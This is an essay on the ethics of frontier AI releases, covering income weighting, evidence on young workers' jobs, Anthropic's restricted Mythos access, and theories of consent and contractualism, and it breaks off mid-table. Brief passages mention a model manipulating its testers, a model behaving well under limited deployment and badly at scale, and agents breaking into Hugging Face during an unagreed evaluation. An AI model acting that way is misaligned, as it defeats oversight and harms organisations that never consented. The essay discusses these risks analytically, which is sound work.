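If every dollar counts equally, the release brings a net gain of $0.4 billion. The weights in the table are $50,000 divided by a person's income, so a dollar counts as 50 cents for someone earning $100,000 and as $2 for someone earning $25,000. With these weights, the release brings a net loss of $0.7 billion. Replacing $50,000 with another figure would not turn the loss into a gain, since it would multiply both groups' weights by the same amount.

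There are two separate reasons for using weights like these. The first is that an extra $100 usually does more for a poor person, who may spend it on food or rent, than for a rich one. The second is that some people think helping the worse off matters more even when the benefit is the same size, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, and so would benefit as much from a hundred-dollar bill as a poor person would. A prioritarian would still prefer that the poor person got it.

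How steeply the weights should fall as income rises is harder to settle. One way to set them is to divide $50,000 by income and raise the result to some power. With a power of zero, every dollar counts the same, and a power of one gives the weights in the table. In the example, the release becomes a net loss at any power above about 0.37. American government guidance from 2023 let agencies use weights of this kind and suggested a power of 1.4. At that power, the release in the example would have a net loss of about $1.2 billion. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. The British Treasury's guidance also allows weights.

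The economist Arnold Harberger objected in the 1970s that income weights would justify very wasteful projects. With the weights in the table, the government could take a dollar from someone earning $100,000, lose 70 cents of it in the process, give the remaining 30 cents to someone earning $25,000, and count this as an improvement. Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that economists have no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. But treating every dollar alike is also a choice of weights, and it implies that $600 matters no more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. Harberger's objection is a good reason not to apply steep weights mechanically, but a weaker reason to ignore income altogether.

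Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. He rejects the view that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that age. That view would favour the young and a later date, but he thinks a long life in good health would still be worth having. His argument assumes that the poor would get the new treatments, and he leaves aside whether some countries or companies would take a larger share of the gains. If the treatments went mainly to rich people, the poor would bear the risk of the launch and benefit much less.

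### Who has gained and lost so far

Developers don't have a ready-made table like the one above. The best evidence about who has lost from AI concerns young workers in the United States, and economists disagree about how much of those workers' losses AI caused.

The leading study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), updated in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11 percent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups had grown by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore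 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than fired the ones they already employed. The falls were largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. This is some evidence that AI is involved, since a general slowdown in hiring wouldn't obviously follow that pattern.

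The Stanford economists say they are describing a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Perhaps most importantly, it shrinks when they adjust for education. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cut this to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They point out that AI may reduce young workers' employment by replacing what they learn at college, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the real effect.

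A rival explanation is that managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners who work from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, so a study of AI exposure alone might pick up the effects of remote work. Analysed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires in occupations well above average in exposure, compared with those well below. When the two were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

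The timing gives them some support. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms and regions advertising more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of beginners.

However, when the Stanford team adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the 18-point fall shrank only to 15 points. The Stanford team tracked how many young people have jobs, while Lambert and Schindler tracked the mix of people being hired. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025, while the Stanford gap kept growing into 2026. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to have ruled out large effects from AI. Remote work seems to explain a substantial part of the fall in junior hiring, but probably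 not everything the Stanford team found.

If young people were losing work on a large scale, more of them should be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that summer rates have ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent since 2022, and quotes the economists' warning that larger effects may still come.

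Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the Stanford one, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a shop manager is not unemployed, although she may earn less for years. In the ADP records, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses in exposed ones, and total employment among 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 1.9 percent. So AI may be changing which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. That is still a loss for some of them, though a smaller one than readers might infer from the 19 percent figure.

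Employers' plans are a little more worrying. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. In an experiment within the survey, managers asked about tasks that needed judgement were less willing to use AI in place of a new recruit than managers asked about routine tasks, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Managers don't always do what they say in surveys, but their answers suggest that beginners who do routine work are most at risk.

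Economists can trace hardly any of this to a particular release. The Stanford team measured changes from the month ChatGPT came out, but they did not isolate its effect or the effects of the many models that followed. To do that, economists would need to compare otherwise similar firms that could and could not use a given model. But most models become available to nearly everyone at once, when competitors have similar ones, and firms take months or years to reorganise their work around them. A developer filling in the invented table for its next model would have to make up most of the entries. It might do better to assess all its releases together over several years.

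### Who gets a model first

Access is easier to trace, because the developer decides who gets it. In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in important software. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar, but did not release it to the public. The eleven named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more.

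Anthropic chose the partners. Its announcement explains the project's purpose but not how the company picked them, how others could apply, or how anyone could appeal. Everyone else had to wait, including any bank, hospital or small software firm that was not invited. In June, the public got access only to the safeguarded Fable 5, and export controls soon excluded foreigners from it.

The restriction fares well under the net-benefit rule. Releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and keeping it in-house would have left the flaws it found unfixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, noting that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

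It is also fairer than the list of partners might suggest. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Giving a model to a few companies that can protect a billion people may do more for the worst off than giving them the model directly. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so partners didn't have to be able to pay its high prices, and donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers.

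But the partners also got private advantages. JPMorganChase could look for holes in its own systems before rival banks could. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and could learn what the new model could do before smaller competitors did. Organisations with old machines or no technical staff may not install the updates, and they become easier to attack once the flaws are known. All eleven named partners are based in the United States, although their software is used worldwide.

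This doesn't mean Anthropic should have given everyone access at the same time. Someone who cares about fair shares might have asked it to publish its criteria, choose partners by how many people they protect, reserve places for hospitals and utilities in poorer countries, and require partners to share what they found. Anthropic did promise to share what it learned with the industry. Meeting these requests would have cost little compared with the project's credits, though choosing partners by open application might have taken weeks the defenders did not have.

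### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Economists often object that a release decision is the wrong place to worry about inequality. The best-known version of this argument comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who wrote in 1994 that the income tax redistributes more efficiently than legal rules do. Suppose courts awarded poor people more than rich people for the same injury. A person who earned more would then receive slightly less in court, which discourages work. The rule would also make people take too much care around some victims and too little around others. An income tax that redistributed the same amount would discourage work too, but it would not distort how careful people are.

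A similar argument applies to the invented release. Blocking it saves each person in the poorer group $600 but costs each person in the richer group $1,000. Suppose instead that the developer releases the model, and the government takes $700 from each richer person and gives it to a poorer one. The richer people end up $300 ahead and the poorer people $100 ahead, so everyone is better off than without the release. Some of the money would be lost to administration and weaker incentives to work, but both groups could still come out ahead if those losses were less than $400 of each $1,000 gained.

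This argument is strong if the government actually pays. In the late 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Critics have pointed out ever since that compensation doesn't help the losers unless they receive it. If Congress never passes the transfer, the poorer group in the example is $600 worse off. To apply the net-benefit rule honestly, a developer has to estimate harms under the taxes and government benefits it actually expects.

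History gives some reason to expect that people harmed by a release will receive little compensation. When imports from China grew rapidly after 1990, American consumers and many firms gained while some manufacturing towns lost a large part of their jobs. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that government payments to the hardest-hit places rose by much less than earnings fell. The United States had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade, but Congress let the programme's authority to take on new cases lapse in 2022. Compensation is even less likely across borders. If call-centre workers in Manila lose their jobs because of a model released in San Francisco, no tax system will move money to them from the model's American customers.

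Kaplow and Shavell's supporters can answer that voters may have considered such transfers and rejected them. If so, a company that holds back a model to protect the poor would be imposing its own view about inequality, as people who want to leave social policy to legislatures complain. Withholding is also a clumsy way to help, because it denies the model to poor people who would have benefited from it. It may not narrow the gap in young people's employment either, since that gap may come from remote work or from other companies' models.

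The objection is therefore a better argument for government action than for letting a company ignore the people who lose out. A developer can't levy taxes, but it can offer cheap access, give an industry notice before a release, or pay for retraining. These measures make most sense when the losers are few and easy to identify, as when a company sells a system designed to replace court interpreters. They make much less sense for a general-purpose model, because nobody can tell which losses it caused.

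### Giving the public a share

If nobody can work out whom a model has harmed, one solution is to give everyone a share of the profits. Alaska similarly set up a fund in 1976 to invest part of its oil revenue. Since 1982, the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, without requiring them to prove that oil drilling has hurt them.

Sam Altman proposed a national version in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). The government would levy an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land, payable in dollars. A fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. Altman estimated that after ten years the fund could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year, assuming company and land values had roughly doubled. Nearly all of that would come from taxing the whole economy,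 since a 2.5 percent tax on a single AI company worth $1 trillion would raise $25 billion, or a little under $100 for each adult.

A company can also commit to sharing its profits without waiting for a new tax. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits far larger than companies have ever made. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely, and it can benefit people in other countries. OpenAI's non-profit foundation held about 26 percent of the company after it reorganised in October 2025, so a large part of any future profits should go to charitable purposes. But the foundation's board chooses those purposes, and the public owns none of the shares.

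Public stakes partly address the complaint that compensation is only hypothetical. Once people own shares or have a legal right to a dividend, a later government has to take something away from them to stop the payments, which is usually harder than never starting them. An equal payment also raises poor people's incomes by a larger percentage. In the invented example, though, $100 for everyone would still leave each person in the poorer group $500 worse off.

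A national fund that holds shares in AI companies has other problems. Shares pay out only if the companies make profits, and competition may pass most of the gains from AI to customers. The fund also does nothing for people in other countries. A government that owns part of OpenAI or Anthropic makes money when the company releases a model, which creates a conflict of interest if the same government has to decide whether the model is too dangerous. The fund could hold non-voting shares, under managers who have no role in regulation, but the government would still have a financial interest in the dividends.

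A company that gave the public a generous stake could more plausibly claim that its releases were fair to people who lose work or income. Dividends would do much less to make a release fair to people killed in an attack that one of its models made possible, because they can't be compensated.

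## The view that the people exposed to the risk must consent

Some philosophers and critics of the AI companies think a developer must get people's consent before putting their lives at risk. A developer can't compensate people who die, but it could ask them beforehand. On this view, a release that would benefit almost everyone can still wrong the people it endangers if they weren't asked.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025, with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a bridge that has begun to lift. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and anyone sane would refuse.

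Häggström admits that the taxi driver's case differs from Altman's. Nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, whereas the taxi example supplies one. A useful model does far more good than saving five minutes, but it may endanger eight billion people instead of four. The driver also asks the passengers first, while Altman does not ask the people he exposes to the risk. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. This is least clear for the stakes, since the benefits grow along with the danger. The world survived the release of GPT-5, but that is weak evidence that the gamble was acceptable, because a driver who jumps the bridge will usually land safely too.

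### How much risk anyone may accept for others

Not every risk requires consent. Even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, and Häggström wouldn't object to a release whose chance of ending civilisation was one in 10^30. He is much less comfortable with a chance of one in a million, because with eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, since decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

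Anyone who wants consent for large risks but not for small ones has to set the threshold between them. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 why this is difficult for people who believe in strong individual rights. They usually think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they set no minimum size for a harm. That makes it hard to justify a minimum probability below which one may risk a stranger's life without asking. Sven Ove Hansson writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that he knows of no theory of rights that solves this problem.

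The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post he wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. It is the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson says his own might be as high as 2 percent. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his, but says it is far below the present risk from AI, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. Many people would dispute that estimate. He replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

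Aaronson would accept a 2 percent risk, but that doesn't show that he may accept it for other people. His preferences are also unusual. Many people would not risk their children's lives for the answers he hopes for, which include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a quantum theory of gravity.

Aaronson applied the 2 percent to a single grand bargain. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because a risk that is acceptable for GPT-5 would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98^n, which is 82 percent after ten releases and just under 50 percent after 35. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach 35 releases in under two years. For the total risk over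 35 releases to stay at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

Assuming that the risks of each release are independent may overstate the total risk. If the only uncertainty is about one fact, such as whether models built with current methods ever turn on people, and the first release would settle it, then surviving that release would show that the others were safe. The total risk would stay at 2 percent. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, because later models are more capable and surviving earlier ones is only limited evidence about them. In either case, people who agreed to one release would not thereby have agreed to the whole series.

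### What informed consent requires

Medicine has the most developed rules about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a single patient who knows no medicine can veto some treatments against the will of many expert physicians. Physicians may act without consent in some cases, such as when a patient arrives unconscious and will die without surgery.

The codes for research on people began with the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments of the Second World War. In the United States, a review board must approve a study before it starts. Dwayne Godwin, in *Non Compos Machinae*, counts roughly 2,300 such boards. They weigh a study's risks against its benefits, require consent, and can stop a trial if the risks change. By contrast, he writes, nobody was in a position to tell Tesla "no" about its driver-assistance feature.

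Informed consent has four main elements: the doctor or researcher discloses the risks, and the person understands them, agrees voluntarily, and can withdraw later. The developer of a frontier model could meet some of these conditions for its users, but almost none for people who never use it.

Developers already disclose a good deal, and customers can read it in a system card. But a surgeon can tell a patient that one in a hundred people gets an infection because surgeons have done the operation many times. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that with a new technology, the information a rational person would need sometimes doesn't exist. Consent may still be possible, since volunteers in the first trial of a drug also agree to risks that nobody has measured. Those volunteers know that the drug will enter their own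 bodies, however, and doctors can usually tell them what kinds of harm to expect. People who don't use an AI system can also read its system card, but they have no particular reason to think it concerns them.

A doctor can check that a patient understands an operation by asking him to explain it in his own words. Similarly, a developer could ask users a few questions before switching on a risky feature, although people tend to click through such screens. The developer has no way to check what people who don't use the system, such as a farmer in Peru, understand about risks like jailbreaks.

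Someone who chooses to use a chatbot does so voluntarily, while a clerk whose manager insists on it does so less voluntarily. People who don't use the chatbot haven't agreed to anything, because nobody asked them to.

Withdrawal is harder still. A user can avoid the model's bad advice by closing her account, but neither she nor a non-user can opt out of a cyberattack that someone else uses the model to carry out.

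A developer could get real consent from its users to the risks they run themselves, such as acting on wrong medical advice or growing too attached to a companion chatbot, and it has little excuse for not trying. But users can't accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of everyone else, just as passengers in a taxi can't consent for a pedestrian it might hit.

### If everyone has a veto

Häggström takes up a dilemma that Hansson has posed for proposals to ask everyone affected for consent. If each person can refuse, a single refusal stops the project, and nobody could build an airport or a power station. If a refusal doesn't stop it, some people have to bear a risk they have rejected. Those people haven't given informed consent, which includes the right to opt out.

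Hansson points out that the same problem comes up in daily life. If people needed actual consent from everyone they put at risk, a pedestrian could forbid her neighbours to drive through town, and they could forbid her to heat her house with coal. The result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates".

Aaronson makes a historical version of the argument. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models, he replies that one could ask the same about the entrepreneurs who brought out the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet. He also thinks that letting frightened people block a technology can be disastrous. In his account, the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel, which brought on the climate crisis. Activists weren't the only reason reactors became expensive, but a veto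 can move a risk to other people instead of removing it. Residents who kept a reactor out of their district avoided its dangers, while people elsewhere breathed the smoke from a coal plant.

These examples don't show that a developer may do as it likes. Cars never threatened to kill everybody at once, and countries could introduce speed limits and seat belts after seeing the crashes. A defender of consent might therefore give each person a veto only over risks of extinction or something close to it. But somebody among eight billion people would certainly refuse, so this amounts to banning any release with a noticeable chance of killing everyone. People who would welcome that ban would do better to argue for it directly, since the result of asking for everyone's consent is already known.

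A woman with incurable cancer could object to a consent requirement because she never consented to die while a model that might have helped her sat unused. Hansson's starting point partly answers her. He holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by the actions of others, though other considerations can sometimes override it. The developer didn't give her cancer, so withholding the model doesn't violate that right. This answer won't satisfy people who judge a release by its outcomes, as Bostrom largely does, because she dies whether or not anyone violated her rights. Much of the disagreement about consent is about whether exposing someone to a danger is worse than leaving them in one.

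### Substitutes for asking everyone

The easiest substitute for asking people's consent is to count their use of a system as consent. Sigal Samuel (2024), a reporter at Vox, considers this objection under the heading "Our use is our consent", and appeals to an old Roman proverb that what touches all should be decided by all. She thinks the proverb applies to superintelligent AI as much as to nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or radio messages to aliens. Some people want a democratic debate before anyone sends such messages, in case the recipients are hostile. The comparison is a good one because astronomers' eagerness to transmit would not amount to consent from everyone else.

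The proverb is less convincing for an ordinary product, since most successful inventions affect nearly everyone a little. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots, and it objects to job losses, online "slop", pollution and the use of other people's work. A writer can reasonably say that a company needed her permission to copy her book, but someone who is just tired of bad AI pictures has a weaker complaint.

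A developer might instead ask what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Imaginary people don't refuse out of spite or hold out for money, so this avoids the veto. But Hansson objects that reasonable people follow different rules about risk. John Rawls thought that people who had to choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it would guard against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever was best on average. Suppose a model offers huge benefits and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Someone who follows Harsanyi's rule might accept it, while someone who always guards against the worst would refuse. A developer can get either answer by deciding which sort of person to imagine. (Whether each person could reasonably object to a release is a different test, with defenders of its own.)

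Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, suggested consent by proxy. The developer would publish the information that a rational person would need, and a group of representatives with similar interests and exposure to the risk would consent for everyone else. Van de Poel asks whether the representatives would have to be unanimous. If so, each of them has a veto, and the rule may again be too strict. He doubts that agreement by a majority would still be informed consent.

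Häggström accepts that informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect a whole society, but he still thinks the AI companies need democratic consent. That would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw nothing like that. Such an election would include people who never buy AI, but it would not give the developer each person's agreement, because the losing side would still bear a risk it had voted against. An American election would also exclude about 96 percent of the people whom human extinction would kill. A vote is better understood as authorising someone to decide, which needs a different justification from individual consent.

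### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson has a proposal that doesn't require asking each person but still treats each one separately. He reaches it by correcting simpler rules.

Hansson starts with the rule that a risk is acceptable if somebody's greater benefit outweighs it. A factory could then poison its neighbours as long as people elsewhere gained enough. If each activity instead had to benefit everyone it endangers by more than the risk it imposes on them, nobody could drive past strangers, who gain nothing from the trip. The rule becomes workable once people can exchange risks. Each person is exposed to the risk from other people's driving and gets to drive in return. People can also exchange different risks, as when two towns each live with a chemical plant whose product the other uses. But such a system could benefit everyone and still be unfair, if a lower class did all the dangerous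 work and ended up barely better off than outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Hansson's view can give a different answer from adding up harms, as his example of a gas leak in a factory shows. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying. Or they can let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of death. On average, the first choice kills 0.9 people and the second kills ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still let the gas out, to avoid treating one man so unfairly. Many people would think that avoiding this unfairness doesn't justify ten deaths. But if the repairman volunteers, most of the unfairness disappears, so actual consent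 still matters when there is someone to ask.

Applying the rule to a release means counting everything a person gains and risks from AI, including from models she never uses. An office worker in Toronto may well gain more than she risks if she uses several models at work and her bank uses others to catch fraud. A herder in Chad faces the same chance of extinction and so far gains much less. To be fair to him, the system would have to offer him more, such as better diagnosis at the nearest clinic, or expose him to less danger.

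Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and the rule doesn't specify who should judge whether a system is equitable. If the developer does, it assumes, without asking the people exposed to the risk, that they would accept it in return for the benefits.

### Release as an experiment on society

Van de Poel also drops the requirement of individual consent, but he keeps more of medicine's other rules. He argues that introducing a technology is an experiment if nobody can know what it will do to society until people use it. He draws on a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but by the time they are clear, society depends on it too much to change it easily. Van de Poel would introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust.

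To work out when such an experiment is acceptable, he took the requirements of three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American "Common Rule") and adapted them to technology, which gave him sixteen conditions.

| Aim | What the experimenters should do |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain the risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; avoid weakening society's resilience |
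| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give the people affected some influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Spare vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

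Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview does fairly well on avoiding harm, because the company widened access in steps, from chosen partners to a public version with safeguards, and could still restrict the model or switch it off.

The last step was much bigger than the others, because opening a model to the public can add millions of users within days. In Mozilla's podcast episode *Crash Test Dummies*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University says that an "experimental phase" is no excuse when a product affects millions of people almost immediately. A developer following van de Poel's condition on scaling up might open a model to 1 percent of its subscribers and wait a month before going further. Lock-in would still be hard to avoid, because switching a model off also does harm once a hospital has rebuilt its booking system around it and lost the staff who knew the old system.

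The condition on social benefits was easy to meet, since the partners were using Mythos to fix security flaws. Van de Poel asks only for good reason to expect some benefit. He doesn't require a calculation that the benefits exceed the harms, because nobody knows enough about a new technology to do one. He also rejects the view that a company may release anything that harms nobody, because an experimental technology always carries a chance of unknown harm, and a company shouldn't expose people to that chance without good reason to expect a social benefit.

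The release did worst on autonomy. Anthropic announced the project publicly but didn't make the release conditional on approval by any democratically legitimate body. A partner could stop using the model, but the customers of a bank that wasn't invited could neither join the experiment nor leave it. Starting with a few users limits the damage from a mistake and gives the developer time to notice it. But unlike in a drug trial, other people may suffer if someone steals or misuses those users' access.

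The results on justice were mixed, since Anthropic supported open-source volunteers but gave its partners private advantages over competitors. Some of the possible harm is also irreversible. If attackers publish a hospital's psychiatric records, the hospital can't make them private again, and van de Poel would want someone to compensate the patients.

Van de Poel regards the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override. For example, if attackers were about to find a flaw in a web browser that a model could also find, the developer might reasonably send the model to the browser's maintainers before any legislature could meet. This flexibility also makes the conditions easy to evade, because a company racing its competitors can nearly always find a reason to hurry.

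Learning by trial and error also requires people to survive the errors. Van de Poel worries that dramatic scenarios distract from more likely problems. His example is "grey goo", tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Häggström thinks extinction through AI is likely enough to decide the matter. If he is right, a gradual release offers little protection against a model that behaves well with few users and badly once it has many.

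The developer also cannot remove the danger by testing the model first. Häggström notes that the developer has to run a model internally to test it, and that a model good enough at manipulation could influence the testers. Testing can harm outsiders too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that Hugging Face had not agreed to join. A rule that required consent only at release would not have protected Hugging Face.

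## The view that the decision must be justified to everyone it affects

If anyone can block a release by refusing consent, someone who refuses out of spite has as much power as someone with a well-founded fear. Some philosophers would therefore count only objections that people have good reason to make. The developer would have to be able to justify the release to each person affected, including people who never use the model, but would not need their actual consent.

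The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has worked out what it takes to justify an action to each person separately. John Rawls and Gerald Gaus worked on the related political problem of how anyone can justify power over people who disagree deeply about religion and morality.

### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. A principle here is a general rule about what people may do in a certain kind of situation. He imagines that the people judging a principle are well informed, under no pressure, and looking for rules that others with the same aim could also accept. Philosophers call this theory contractualism because it appeals to an imaginary agreement.

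Suppose a developer wants to sell a tool that imitates anyone's voice, without checking that the person has agreed. If developers generally did this, fraudsters would imitate people's children on the phone, and some pensioners would lose their savings. If a principle required developers to check, an honest customer would spend five minutes proving that the voice was his own. The pensioner's complaint is much more serious than the customer's, so she can reasonably reject a principle that allows developers to skip the check, and selling the tool without it is wrong.

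Scanlon does not let people add their complaints together, even when many small losses make a large total, as when ten million customers lose five minutes each, or about 95 years in total. He imagines a man trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his. Under the net-benefit rule, a large enough audience could justify not interrupting the match.

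A complaint must also rest on reasons that anyone in the same position would have, such as a pensioner's fear of fraud, rather than on one man's dislike of the developer's chief executive. This requirement lets contractualism avoid giving each person a veto, which is what makes universal consent unworkable. It also means a person's actual agreement is not decisive, since he may have agreed without knowing the facts.

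Contractualist ideas have already entered AI research, mainly in work on how models should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should align AI systems with standards that the people concerned negotiate and agree on, instead of adding up everyone's preferences. But releasing a model that follows such standards perfectly could still be wrong, for example if thieves could easily steal its weights and retrain it.

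### A tiny risk for each person and a hundred deaths

Most releases aren't certain to harm anyone, so a contractualist has to decide how strongly people can complain about a risk. Suppose a release gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On average 100 people will die, and if the risks are independent, at least one death is practically certain.

One can assess the release by each person's prospects before the event, which philosophers call the *ex ante* reading. American government agencies typically value preventing a death at somewhat over $10 million, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth a little over $10. Anyone who expects to gain more than that from the model has reason to want it released. Someone who bears the risk and gains nothing has a complaint worth about $10, but a customer who would lose a tool worth $200 to him has a larger complaint against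 a ban, so on a simple comparison the release is permissible. Hansson would be stricter, because he thinks a system that exposes someone to risk must work to her advantage.

The other way, which philosophers call the *ex post* reading, is to start from the deaths that result. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will lead to someone's death, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even though we cannot yet say who it will be. No customer's complaint about losing a useful tool would be as serious, so the release would be wrong unless it also spared someone a comparable loss, for example by catching cancers that doctors miss. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equally serious complaints, so releasing a model that saved 300 lives and caused 100 deaths might still be justified.

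Judging a decision by looking back from the deaths it causes seems too strict. It would also count against air travel and large building projects, which kill some people whom nobody can name in advance, often for other people's convenience. In 1998, Scanlon gave the victims' complaints full weight but replied that a principle requiring more than reasonable precautions would be too confining. That explains why builders must take precautions, but not why precautions are enough when the builders know someone will die anyway. Scanlon has since moved towards judging risks before the event.

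Johann Frick supports that move in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with the case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if everyone got the second vaccine, yet a parent thinking only of her own child would probably choose it. A health service that made the same choice for each child would seem to wrong no one.

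But judging a plan only by the risks people face beforehand seems to permit too much. Suppose a company held a lottery among 100 million people and performed lethal experiments on the 100 losers to benefit everyone. Each person's risk beforehand would again be one in a million. Frick responds by dividing the plan into steps and asking whether the company could justify each step to each person, given what it knows by then. Once it has drawn the names, it cannot justify the next step to the people it is about to kill.

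The same reasoning applies after a release. When a developer opens a model to the public, it may not know who will be harmed. If its monitoring later shows that criminals are using the model to rob customers of one bank, the risk to those customers is no longer tiny, and the developer needs a new justification for leaving the model as it is. It also must not keep their complaints small by choosing not to monitor for harm.

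The average can mislead even before release, as three invented cases with the same number of expected deaths show.

| Invented release, 100 million people | Expected deaths | Greatest risk to any one person | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
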